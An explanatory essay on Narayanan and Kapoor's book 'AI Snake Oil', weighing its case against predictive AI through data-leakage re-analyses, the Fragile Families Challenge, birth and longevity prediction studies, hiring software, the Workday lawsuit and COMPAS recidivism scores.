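# "AI Snake Oil" (2024) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: its case against predictive AI and overclaimed products

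## What do the authors call AI snake oil, and how did the book come about?

*AI Snake Oil* is a book about artificial intelligence by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, who was a doctoral student there when Princeton University Press published it in September 2024. The subtitle is *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do, What It Can't, and How to Tell the Difference*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the name "AI" covers technologies with little in common, and that people who confuse them make expensive mistakes. Programs that write text and draw pictures have improved fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the programs that companies and governments use to forecast what a particular person will do mostly don't work and probably never will, because human behaviour is hard to predict by any method.

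The book opens by imagining a world where people have no separate words for cars, bicycles and rockets and call them all "vehicles". They argue over whether vehicles are bad for the environment, with one side thinking of trucks and the other of bicycles. After an advance in rocketry, they call car dealers to ask when faster models will arrive. Swindlers do well because buyers can't tell which claims are plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor think public discussion of AI is roughly in this state. ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants are both called AI, though they differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

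Narayanan and Kapoor sort AI into types and treat each separately. Generative AI produces content on request, such as a chatbot's answer or, in their example, a picture of a cow wearing a pink sweater in a kitchen. Predictive AI estimates a future outcome to guide a decision now. For example, a judge deciding on bail may get a score for how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. Content moderation AI decides which social media posts break a platform's rules. A simple example is a program that detects nudity in photographs.

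The book's definition of predictive AI is broader than its argument against it. *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024) reprints an extract whose examples include forecasting whether a machine will fail in the next month. Human behaviour doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting such a failure, and the authors don't claim it does. Their target is prediction about individual people, and even there Narayanan makes exceptions. In the CXOTalk interview *AI Snake Oil Exposed*, he defended credit scoring, arguing that a bank that ignored risk would go out of business. He also defended using AI to pick tax returns for audit, saying that an audit ends in a fine only for people who have cheated. His defence of audits is partly moral, since it concerns how a wrong prediction affects the person. "Predictive AI does not work" is therefore best read as a rule with exceptions,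 some of which have little to do with accuracy.

### Snake oil, harm and facial recognition

Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". Snake oil was a patent medicine that Clark Stanley sold at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. In 1917, federal investigators found that the bottles held mineral oil, what seemed to be beef fat, red pepper and turpentine, as Hendrix (2024) recounts in *AI Snake Oil*.

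Anyone with the right data can check whether a product works, but showing that it *cannot* work requires an argument about the limits of prediction. The authors' wording of this second claim varies. They write "perhaps cannot" on the page about the book in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, while Narayanan tends to say "probably" in interviews. Because the definition includes "as advertised", it judges a product against the seller's claims. Narayanan told CXOTalk that much of what vendors sell is regression, a statistical method more than a century old, under a new name. Regression can find real patterns, but for him the product becomes snake oil when the seller promises, say, to judge a candidate's fitness for a job from a video. He thinks outright deception is rare, and gives the example of DoNotPay, which got into trouble with the US Federal Trade Commission for advertising a "robot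 lawyer" it had not built.

A chart in the book plots whether the claims for a product are true against whether the product does harm, two questions that the phrase "snake oil" tends to conflate. Murray reports in *How to spot real value in AI* that Narayanan put much the same questions to business leaders: does the tool work as claimed, and could it cause harm even if it does? He said that software that claims to catch students using AI for their homework fails on both counts, because it flags the wrong students, often those whose first language isn't English. Spellcheck works and hurts nobody, and people have stopped calling it AI. The chart is useful because it also includes products that do what their sellers promise and are dangerous anyway.

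Facial recognition is the authors' usual example of that. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a program has a right answer to learn from, and with enough photographs it becomes accurate. Narayanan worries about the technology because it is accurate. A government can use it to pick one face out of a crowd, and he told CXOTalk that China and Russia have used it for mass surveillance.

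But the book also recounts the false arrests of six Black people after errors by facial recognition tools. These cases don't fit the same spot on the chart, because the harm came from the software being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the technology is accurate *when properly used*, and their position depends heavily on that qualifier. The claim that software can match two good photographs is different from the claim that it can name a suspect well enough to justify an arrest. They reject altogether a third claim, that it can judge from a face whether someone will be good at a job. The chart works if each point stands for a product together with a claim and a use, but it works badly for a whole technology. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same complaint about the word "AI".

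### From a talk to a book

Kapoor told NDTV that in 2019 someone inside a company that sold hiring software called Narayanan in confidence. The company claimed it could predict job performance from a 30-second video interview, but the caller said it was selling snake oil and that the tools didn't work and probably never could. That November, Narayanan opened a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a product of this kind. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he described it as "an elaborate random number generator".

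In the talk, Narayanan divided AI uses into three groups by where their errors come from. "Perception" covered tasks such as identifying a song or a face, transcribing speech and reading medical scans, where there is little ambiguity about the right answer. "Automating judgment" covered spam filters, hate speech detection and essay grading. Reasonable people disagree about these decisions, so he expected the software to improve but never become perfect. "Predicting social outcomes" covered forecasting repeat offences, job performance, terrorist risk or which children are in danger at home. He called these uses "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can see the future.

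His key claim was that AI does not predict social outcomes substantially better than a person adding up points for a few features by hand. He called this falsifiable and offered to change his mind. The claim is milder than saying that such AI doesn't work, because software that only matched a decent points system would still predict something, even though it would waste money and be harder to explain. One of his examples of a hand-scored prediction is penalty points on a driving licence, which he noted some studies find reasonably well calibrated.

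Narayanan put the slides online on 19 November 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* that people downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and that 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or book arrived within two days. Narayanan held off because he thought he didn't understand the subject well enough. In the autumn of 2020 he taught a Princeton course, "Limits to Prediction", on whether everything becomes predictable with enough data. He taught it with the sociologist Matthew Salganik, who had led the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict children's lives that supplied the talk's main evidence. Kapoor took the course. He had come from Facebook, where, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, he had helped build AI for content moderation.

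Narayanan and Kapoor started a Substack newsletter called *AI Snake Oil* in 2022. They announced the book there and tried out many of its arguments on subscribers, though they largely kept back the chapter on why the future is hard to predict. In 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after their next project. The paperback came out that September with a new preface and epilogue.

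*A sneak peek into the book*, an early outline published in AI as Normal Technology, still followed the structure of the talk. It grouped content moderation with essay grading and self-harm prevention as examples of automated judgment. The 2024 book has a long chapter on generative AI and none on perception, and it covers only content moderation in place of the broader category of automated judgment.

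The new categories give generative AI its own place. The only generative technology on the 2019 slides was deepfakes, which Narayanan filed under perception while admitting that they didn't quite belong there. A book for general readers in 2024 could hardly do the same with ChatGPT. The new names also match products that readers have met, but they lose the explanation built into the old ones. The name "automating judgment" helped explain why a task resists automation, whereas "content moderation" only describes what the software is for. That type overlaps with generative AI, since vendors now sell language models to do the moderating. Dropping "social outcomes" also allowed the pump to count as "predictive AI".

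### Data leakage

Almost all the readings for the Princeton course suggested that predictions about the social world faced strong limits, whatever the method. The exception was civil war, where several recent papers reported that machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in example data, predicted outbreaks far better than older statistical methods did. Kapoor and Narayanan set out to learn why, and found data leakage.

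To measure how well a model predicts, researchers fit it to one part of their data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. Leakage is any flaw in collecting, sampling or preparing the data that creates a link between the model's inputs and the outcome that won't exist in the real setting, which makes the score too high. Information can pass between the training and test sets, or an input can reveal the outcome. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The test cases may also differ from those the claim is about, as when researchers claim a model works for new patients but test it on existing ones.

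Narayanan and Kapoor searched the literature on civil war and found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate training and test sets, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, the same four that claimed complex machine learning beat logistic regression, the decades-old standard method. All four had appeared in top-ten political science journals. In one, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so each set contained information from the other. Two others misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The fourth used proxies for civil war as inputs and reached near-perfect accuracy.

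With the errors corrected, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and nearly disappeared in the fourth, where the lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Readers could not have found the errors from the papers' text alone; they needed the code. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One had a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for its reported AUC of 0.85.

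This is strong evidence that the newer methods had no real lead, but it doesn't show that civil wars are unpredictable, since logistic regression may itself predict them usefully. The authors write on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that such a failure shows that the evidence was inadequate, but doesn't necessarily mean the claim is wrong. Their list there of papers with such pitfalls, most of them found by other researchers, grew from 329 in 17 fields in 2022 to 648 in 30 fields by May 2024. They collected these from existing reviews, not a random sample, so the totals are minimums and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

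A second re-analysis concerned pop music. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, played 24 recent songs, 13 hits and 11 flops, to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A commercial platform turned the heart data into a score for "immersion". A simple model using two measures sorted the songs into hits and flops with 69 percent accuracy. Because 24 songs are too few for machine learning, the researchers then generated 10,000 artificial data points resembling the real ones, trained a more complex model on half of them and tested it on the other half, where it reached 97 percent accuracy.

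The order of those steps was the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same 24 songs. The final model gave almost all its weight to a method that classifies a point by looking up its nearest neighbours in the training data, which makes it especially easy to benefit from near-copies. Merritt and colleagues also tested the model on the original songs and got 23 of 24 right, but they had made the artificial data from those same songs. Kapoor and Narayanan explain on a Princeton University page that they could reach 100 percent accuracy on the artificial data, but that accuracy was little better than random when they split the data properly. In the original paper's discussion section, Merritt and colleagues concede that they had no outside songs to test on and that the model "might have overfitted the data", but the title and abstract don't include this warning.

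### Who feeds the hype

Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers, companies and journalists each contribute to hype, and the hit-song paper is an example. Researchers gain from striking results and often withhold what others would need to check them. The study's only sensors measured heartbeats, but Kapoor and Narayanan counted 70 uses of "neural" and "brain" in the paper and five of "heart" and "cardiac". The team also had not released the code needed to repeat the analysis. In the early outline, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a check of 400 papers from leading AI conferences, none of which documented its methods fully enough for an independent team to verify the work.

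Companies face fewer constraints because nobody requires them to publish evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that investors and customers seldom examine accuracy claims closely, and that the vagueness of the term "AI" lets firms benefit from the prestige of unrelated advances, sometimes for a service that people are running by hand behind the scenes. Academic studies can also involve commercial interests. For example, the hit-song paper lists the maker of the immersion platform among its affiliations.

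Kapoor and Narayanan also blame journalists, saying that shrunken newsrooms rewrite press releases, add a quotation and a picture of a robot, and publish. The 97 percent example fits this criticism less well, because Scientific American reported the figure but also quoted other specialists in hit prediction who weren't ready to declare victory. A reporter could offer no more than that kind of general doubt when the decisive fault lay in the data analysis, and the civil war papers had passed expert review at leading journals. The case against researchers is the best documented of the three, because Kapoor and Narayanan could obtain data and redo the calculations, whereas their complaint about companies is that the data is missing.

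Narayanan told Hendrix that organizations buy such software because broken AI appeals to broken institutions, not because they are stupid. A personnel department with a thousand applications for one post needs to shrink the pile and have an excuse for doing so, and a program that picks ten candidates more or less at random lets it do both.

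## Can AI predict what will happen to a person?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about predicting people's lives need different kinds of evidence. In 2019, Narayanan claimed that AI does not predict substantially better than a hand-scored points system. Researchers can test this by running both methods on the same people, and a few tests in which AI did much better would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that predictions about individuals are inaccurate whichever method produces them. Testing this requires comparing predictions with what later happened and deciding how much error is too much.

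In their 2024 book, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that predictive AI "will likely never work", a line quoted in Science News. Failed attempts alone can't establish this, because someone might succeed next year with better data. The claim needs an argument that much of the error will remain no matter what data people collect or what models they build.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

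The book's main evidence about predicting individual lives is Salganik's 2017 contest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Narayanan is one of its many authors. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited homes and given vocabulary tests.

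The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half the families, they also released six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had joined a job training programme. Participants had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams and scored them on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

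The score was R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Narayanan wrote in his 2019 slides that most people seem to expect an R² between 0.5 and 0.8, and that many of the experts organising the contest also had high expectations.

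Salganik and colleagues also built a benchmark using ordinary regression on four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best submission and better than many of the others.

The teams used a wide range of methods but made much the same mistakes. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth, and averaging submissions barely improved accuracy. The errors were largest for children with unusually high or low grades and for families who went through an eviction or a layoff, the cases a school or a social worker would most want to find.

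These results support the 2019 claim and the claim of low accuracy, at least for these families, but they don't support "never". Salganik and colleagues warn that they tested six outcomes in one study, and that other data or shorter time gaps might give different results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that the scores suggest predictions from the data usually available will be poor, especially for young people and marginalised groups, but don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable.

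The organisers may have happened to pick six hard outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one. Salganik is a co-author and the families are the same, so this extends the finding to new outcomes but not to new people. Cantrell and colleagues also used only standard, widely available methods, so newer ones might do better.

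### Why the predictions fail

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why lives are hard to predict. In an early outline of the book, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cite sudden shocks, such as a layoff or a lottery win, and small events that compound, such as an emergency room visit whose bills affect a family for years.

Some of the contest's organisers looked for such things by interviewing 40 families from the study (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's predictions. The lead interviewer in each case didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

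A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a stable early childhood. After she turned nine, when the data stopped, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and dropped out. Charles, who went to school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His average that term was 1.75 out of 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother sent him back upstairs. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. That information existed, but nobody had collected it. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option available but did not convey that there were physical fights at home.

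These are explanations after the fact, and plenty of children lose a parent and keep their grades up. But they fit a piece of mathematics that Lundberg and colleagues use to split the error in two. Write X for everything the data record about a child, Y for the child's outcome and f(X) for the prediction. Then, on average:

(Y − f(X))² = variance of Y among children with the same X + (f(X) − mean of Y among children with the same X)²

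Lundberg and colleagues call the first term on the right irreducible error. Two children with identical data can still turn out differently, and no method that uses only those data can tell them apart. The other term is learning error, which arises because researchers don't know the true average outcome for each kind of child and have to estimate it from a limited sample.

"Irreducible" error is fixed only for a given set of data, so the term supports the book's "never" less than it seems to. Part of the error would have gone away if a survey had asked about Lola's neighbour. But adding questions tends to make the learning problem worse. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived. Data on more families would reduce learning error but wouldn't have helped predict the outcome for Bella, whose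 father died after the data ended. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be the norm for surveys like this one, except where the time gap is very short or an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. They also say that the interviews revealed no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem of missing data with three imaginary defendants who have the same age, number of past offences and number of relatives with criminal histories. One is remorseful, another is innocent and the third intends to complete the crime, but software gives all three the same score because its data doesn't record these differences.

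Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people change their behaviour once they know that a prediction matters. Their example is a plan to give kidneys first to the patients who would live longest after a transplant. Younger patients would have moved up the queue if their kidneys failed sooner, so the plan gave them a reason not to look after themselves. Patients and doctors spotted the problem, and the designers dropped the plan. This is a good argument against the policy, but the software might still have predicted survival well. Predictions become less accurate when people fake the inputs, as when a job applicant arranges books behind the chair for a video interview.

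These reasons are not equally strong. No method can account for shocks that occur after the data ends. But data is sometimes missing because collecting it costs too much, and how much people game a system depends on what they stand to gain.

### How much of the error is chance?

To separate chance from poor data, researchers need an outcome for which they can estimate the role of chance independently. Births are unusually good for this because biologists know a fair amount about how long conception takes and how often pregnancies fail. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Kapoor and Salganik co-authored the paper. Participants first used a survey of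 1,382 people, and a smaller group then used government registers covering about six million.

Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, a kind of average of two percentages. One is the share of the people a model picked who did have a child, and the other is the share of the people who had a child that the model picked. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model scored 0.76. It picked out 66 percent of the people who had a child, and 91 percent of its picks were right. The best register model scored 0.59. It picked out 64 percent of the people who had a child, but only 55 percent of its picks were right. Births were more common in the survey sample, which accounts for part of the gap. A large language model trained on life histories written out as text scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method based on decision trees.

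These results are awkward for Narayanan's 2019 claim because machine learning substantially outperformed a short formula. A regression on a few basic facts, such as age, partner, education and existing children, scored only 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers, and the best models tripled those scores. On the survey, though, a formula based on one question, whether and when people intended to have a child, scored 0.64. A short formula can therefore get fairly close to the best model if somebody thinks to ask the right question. It probably also matters that the respondents had no reason to lie, unlike a defendant asked about future crimes.

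To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck determined who had a child. Luck covered the timing of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A model given everything except luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 on the simulated registers, depending on how many births came from failed contraception.

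Chance in reproduction alone therefore rules out perfect prediction, but the best real models are much less accurate than the simulation's limit. The true limit must be lower, because the simulation left out every other kind of luck, such as a relationship that ends unexpectedly. Nobody knows how much lower. More records of the same kind are unlikely to close the gap, since accuracy on the registers hardly rose after about 100,000 people. This supports a weaker claim than the book's: prediction has a limit, current methods haven't reached it, and getting closer will take different information, not just more records.

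Lifespan looks even harder to predict. In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer describe a 2026 study of 121,000 American men born in 1910 who died between the ages of 65 and 95. At 65, college graduates could expect to live nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling, yet a combination of seven machine learning methods explained just 1.3 percent of the variation in age at death. Within each education group, some men died in their late sixties and others lived into their nineties. The inputs were social and economic facts from the 1940 census, when the men were about 30, so adding later medical records would presumably improve the predictions.

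The closest thing to a counterexample is *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), which used a different kind of information. Its language models worked from essays to make predictions about people born in Great Britain in 1958. According to the paper, the result may not carry over to today's pupils. Still, an essay can hold detail that a tick box loses, and Lundberg and colleagues' account suggests that such detail would improve predictions.

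### What an R² of 0.2 is worth

Jason Collins, who blogs about behavioural economics and data science, accepts the contest's numbers but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make them sound weaker than they are. In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil* (2026), he points out that an R² of 0.2 corresponds, under certain assumptions, to a correlation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) between predicted and actual outcomes.

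Suppose a school with 1,000 students wants to help the 100 who need it most. If it picks 100 at random, it will find about 10 of them. If it picks the 100 with the worst predicted outcomes, it will find nearly 30, almost three times as many. It will still miss about 70 of the neediest students and spend money on about 70 others. If the predictions had an R² of 0.05, it would find about 18.

The book describes the best models as "only slightly better than a coin flip", a phrase Collins quotes. That comparison is hard to defend for grades or hardship, because they are not yes-or-no outcomes and an R² of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average. It makes more sense for eviction, layoff and job training, but R² is a poor guide to how useful those predictions are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that eviction happened to 6 percent of families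 in the training data and layoff to 21 percent, which makes their R² values difficult to compare.

Rare events also lower R². Suppose a model correctly sorts families into two equal halves, one with a 10 percent risk of eviction and the other with 2 percent. Its R² would be only about 0.03, but the sorting would still be useful to a charity with limited money.

Collins is right about the wording, then, because whether accuracy is "low" depends on what the prediction is used for. Finding 30 of the 100 neediest students is useful when a mistake means some unnecessary tutoring, but the same accuracy would be alarming if a mistake meant jail. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

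But the example supports prediction more than it supports AI, because the four-variable benchmark would find nearly as many students. Collins sees this, and criticizes the book for not recommending simple, transparent rules even though it reports how well they do. Narayanan did recommend them in 2019, when he described manual scoring on his closing slide as "far more transparent, and worth considering".

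### Human judgment and lotteries

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto objects that the book compares AI with perfection when it should compare it with the people who would otherwise decide who gets an intensive care bed, a job or parole. He argues that people deciding by intuition are inconsistent and biased, and that decades of research show simple rules do better. For example, unstructured job interviews predict performance less well than scores based on structured data. He adds that people can game human judges as well as software, and gives the example of a friend with perfect vision who wore fake glasses to an interview to look smarter.

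Narayanan had already conceded much of this. He wrote in a note on his 2019 slides, but did not say in the talk, that in many domains simple formulas are more accurate than experts with years of training. He credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the explanation that people are "noisy". Two experts given the same file often disagree, and the same expert may judge it differently a week later, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time.

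Inzlicht and Narayanan agree that formulas often outperform people, but they disagree about what follows from that. Inzlicht's own example of an algorithm is a weighted score for graduate school applicants that anyone could work out with a pencil. He then says that AI makes such rules faster, easier to apply to large numbers of cases and, if well designed, less biased. Speed is a real advantage in a system like Canada's, where he notes that more than 260,000 people sought asylum in 2023 and a decision takes about four years. But on the Fragile Families data, machine learning was very little more accurate than simple formulas. The evidence is better that software can outperform the people who now make decisions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that a machine learning model could cut the number of people held before trial by 40 percent with no rise in crime.

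The book proposes deciding partly by lottery when prediction is weak. Inzlicht first describes this as drawing prisoners' names from a hat to decide parole. In a footnote, he adds that Narayanan and Kapoor want the draw to come after some initial selection, and replies that anyone who makes such a selection concedes that prediction works to some degree.

A lottery does throw away useful information, but that is consistent with using one among people with similar scores. With an R² of 0.2, a score can separate strong applicants from weak ones on average but is almost no help in predicting which of two similar applicants will do better. Drawing lots between them loses little accuracy and stops anyone from treating a tiny difference as meaningful. The loss grows as the pool widens. Inzlicht himself accepts lotteries where prediction is very poor, and mentions research grants as a possible case.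 Parole is a much harder case because releasing the wrong person may hurt someone who was never in the pool.

### Forecasts of world events

When they announced the book, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the limits to prediction they had found in the readings for their Princeton course apply to "massive geopolitical events" as much as to a child's school results. They took this as very strong evidence that the limits are inherent, because the choice of method hardly mattered.

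AI has since become much better at forecasting public events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*; Hindustan Times, 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reported a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

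Such a large change in one year is evidence against the idea that method hardly matters, at least for this kind of question. It is much weaker evidence that individual lives are predictable. The contests rank forecasters against each other, so a tie shows that the bots are about as good as the best people, who may themselves often be wrong. A forecaster can score well by answering "60 percent" to questions where that is the right level of confidence, without knowing which of the events will happen.

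The bots also have different information to work with. Journalists and officials write constantly about wars and elections, and a bot can read what they write up to the day it answers. Nobody was writing about Bella, and predicting her outcome meant looking six years ahead. A fair test would give the new systems the Fragile Families data, or something richer, check their predictions against what happened to the children, and compare their accuracy with that of the four-variable benchmark.

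## Do the predictive tools used in hiring, courts and healthcare work?

The second chapter of *AI Snake Oil* builds on *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a study that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with two other researchers. The study examined decisions about individuals that rest on a machine-learning forecast of their future, such as admitting college applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. This category excludes decisions made by software that copies admissions officers' past choices, because that software doesn't forecast anything.

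Wang and colleagues went through 387 news reports, papers, contest descriptions and other documents, found 47 possible applications of predictive tools and picked eight for close study. These tools predict who will commit a crime while awaiting trial, mistreat a child, do well in a job, drop out of college, repay a loan, attempt suicide, need extra medical care or cost a life insurer money. The researchers checked each tool for seven flaws and concluded that all eight tools had all of them.

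Wang and colleagues had concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 pairs of tool and flaw. For the other 34 they had partial or circumstantial evidence, such as research on a similar tool or their own argument. Twelve of the 22 concern two heavily studied tools, COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate. None of the 22 concerns Velogica, the life insurance tool. Wang and colleagues reply that the gaps often reflect company secrecy or a lack of research. That is a good reason to demand data, but it doesn't show that the tools fail.

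The team chose the eight because the decisions were serious, the tools were widespread and enough documentation existed, so they aren't a random sample either. The argument for generalising is that the flaws arise at steps common to all such tools: choosing an outcome to predict, learning from past cases and acting on the score. On this basis, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a post in the authors' newsletter, describes the entire category as "likely similarly flawed".

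This reasoning is more useful for predicting flaws than for judging how much damage they do, which requires evidence from individual cases. For example, one criticism of Upstart, an online lender, is that its model learns only from people who got loans. Every lender has that problem, including the ones whose credit scoring Narayanan defends.

### Hiring

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that companies claim to judge a candidate's warmth or openness from a thirty-second video but have released no verifiable evidence that this works. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested one such product, from the Munich startup Retorio. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated an actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated another candidate as much more conscientious in front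 of a bookshelf or a picture than a plain wall. Changes to the sound made little difference. Retorio replied that such things also count in a normal job interview.

An employer who buys the software to avoid snap judgments gets more of them. The journalists' tests show that an applicant can change a score without changing anything relevant to the job. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The tests don't prove that the scores are worthless, because the journalists tested only a few people and didn't compare any score with later job performance.

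Some performance figures exist for HireVue, an American vendor that dropped its facial analysis in 2021 after a public outcry. Wang and colleagues cite reported AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 across several industries. If those hold up, the software predicts better than chance, unlike the "elaborate random number generator" of Narayanan's 2019 talk. But it predicts stand-ins for good work, such as sales figures, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, or clients' ratings of a tutor. These can be misleading, since someone can sell a lot and still drive customers away by being rude.

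HireVue's custom models also need data from 400 people who hold the job. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done, and future applicants may differ from current staff. Wang and colleagues use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of gap between the training data and the people a tool is used on.

Bias audits don't show whether the scores predict anything. The fairness standard reported for HireVue is the American four-fifths rule, under which any protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. A program that picked candidates at random would, on average, pass because it would select every group at the same rate. HireVue released an audit in 2020, but anyone who downloaded it had to agree not to copy or distribute the contents, and Wang and colleagues don't count it as public.

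The main American lawsuit over hiring software is about discrimination too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time. The judge threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). She let the lawsuit go ahead on the claim of "disparate impact", which concerns neutral-looking practices that hit one group harder than others.

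In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for that step is low, and the court's decision was not a ruling on who is right. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants.

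According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that employers make the decisions. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

So far the court in the Workday case has not found that the software discriminates, or ruled on whether it picks good workers. One disputed feature compares a résumé with a job posting, which doesn't require forecasting. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which would make it more like the predictive AI the book criticizes, but Workday denies this. The court could still consider the software's validity, because US law lets a defendant answer a disparate impact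 claim about race or sex by showing that the selection method is related to the job.

### Courts

COMPAS turns a defendant's answers to 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10, where 8 and above counts as high risk. The questions include whether a parent has been to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*.

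In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used by courts, was right 65 percent of the time about whether police would arrest a defendant again within two years. COMPAS uses more than a hundred questions, but a formula that used only age and the number of prior offences was right 67 percent of the time. The extra questions don't seem to improve accuracy, which makes it doubtful that the tool is worth what courts pay for it.

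How good 65 percent accuracy is depends on the base rate, or how common re-arrest is. In these data it was 48 percent, so predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody would be right 52 percent of the time. For violent crime the base rate was 11 percent. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, measured COMPAS at 89 percent accuracy there, the same as predicting that nobody would be re-arrested. The 65 percent is the more impressive result because it is 13 points better than predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody, while the 89 percent is no better.

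AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how well a tool ranks people. The book cites a finding of this kind from the news organisation ProPublica. When one defendant went on to re-offend and another didn't, COMPAS gave the re-offender the higher score 64 percent of the time. This is close to the 65 percent figure but measures something different.

Narayanan and Kapoor call 64 percent only slightly better than a coin flip. Collins finds that description "kind of ridiculous" for a tool that ranks the pair correctly almost two times in three. As with the predictions about schoolchildren, how useful the tool is depends on the consequences of a mistake.

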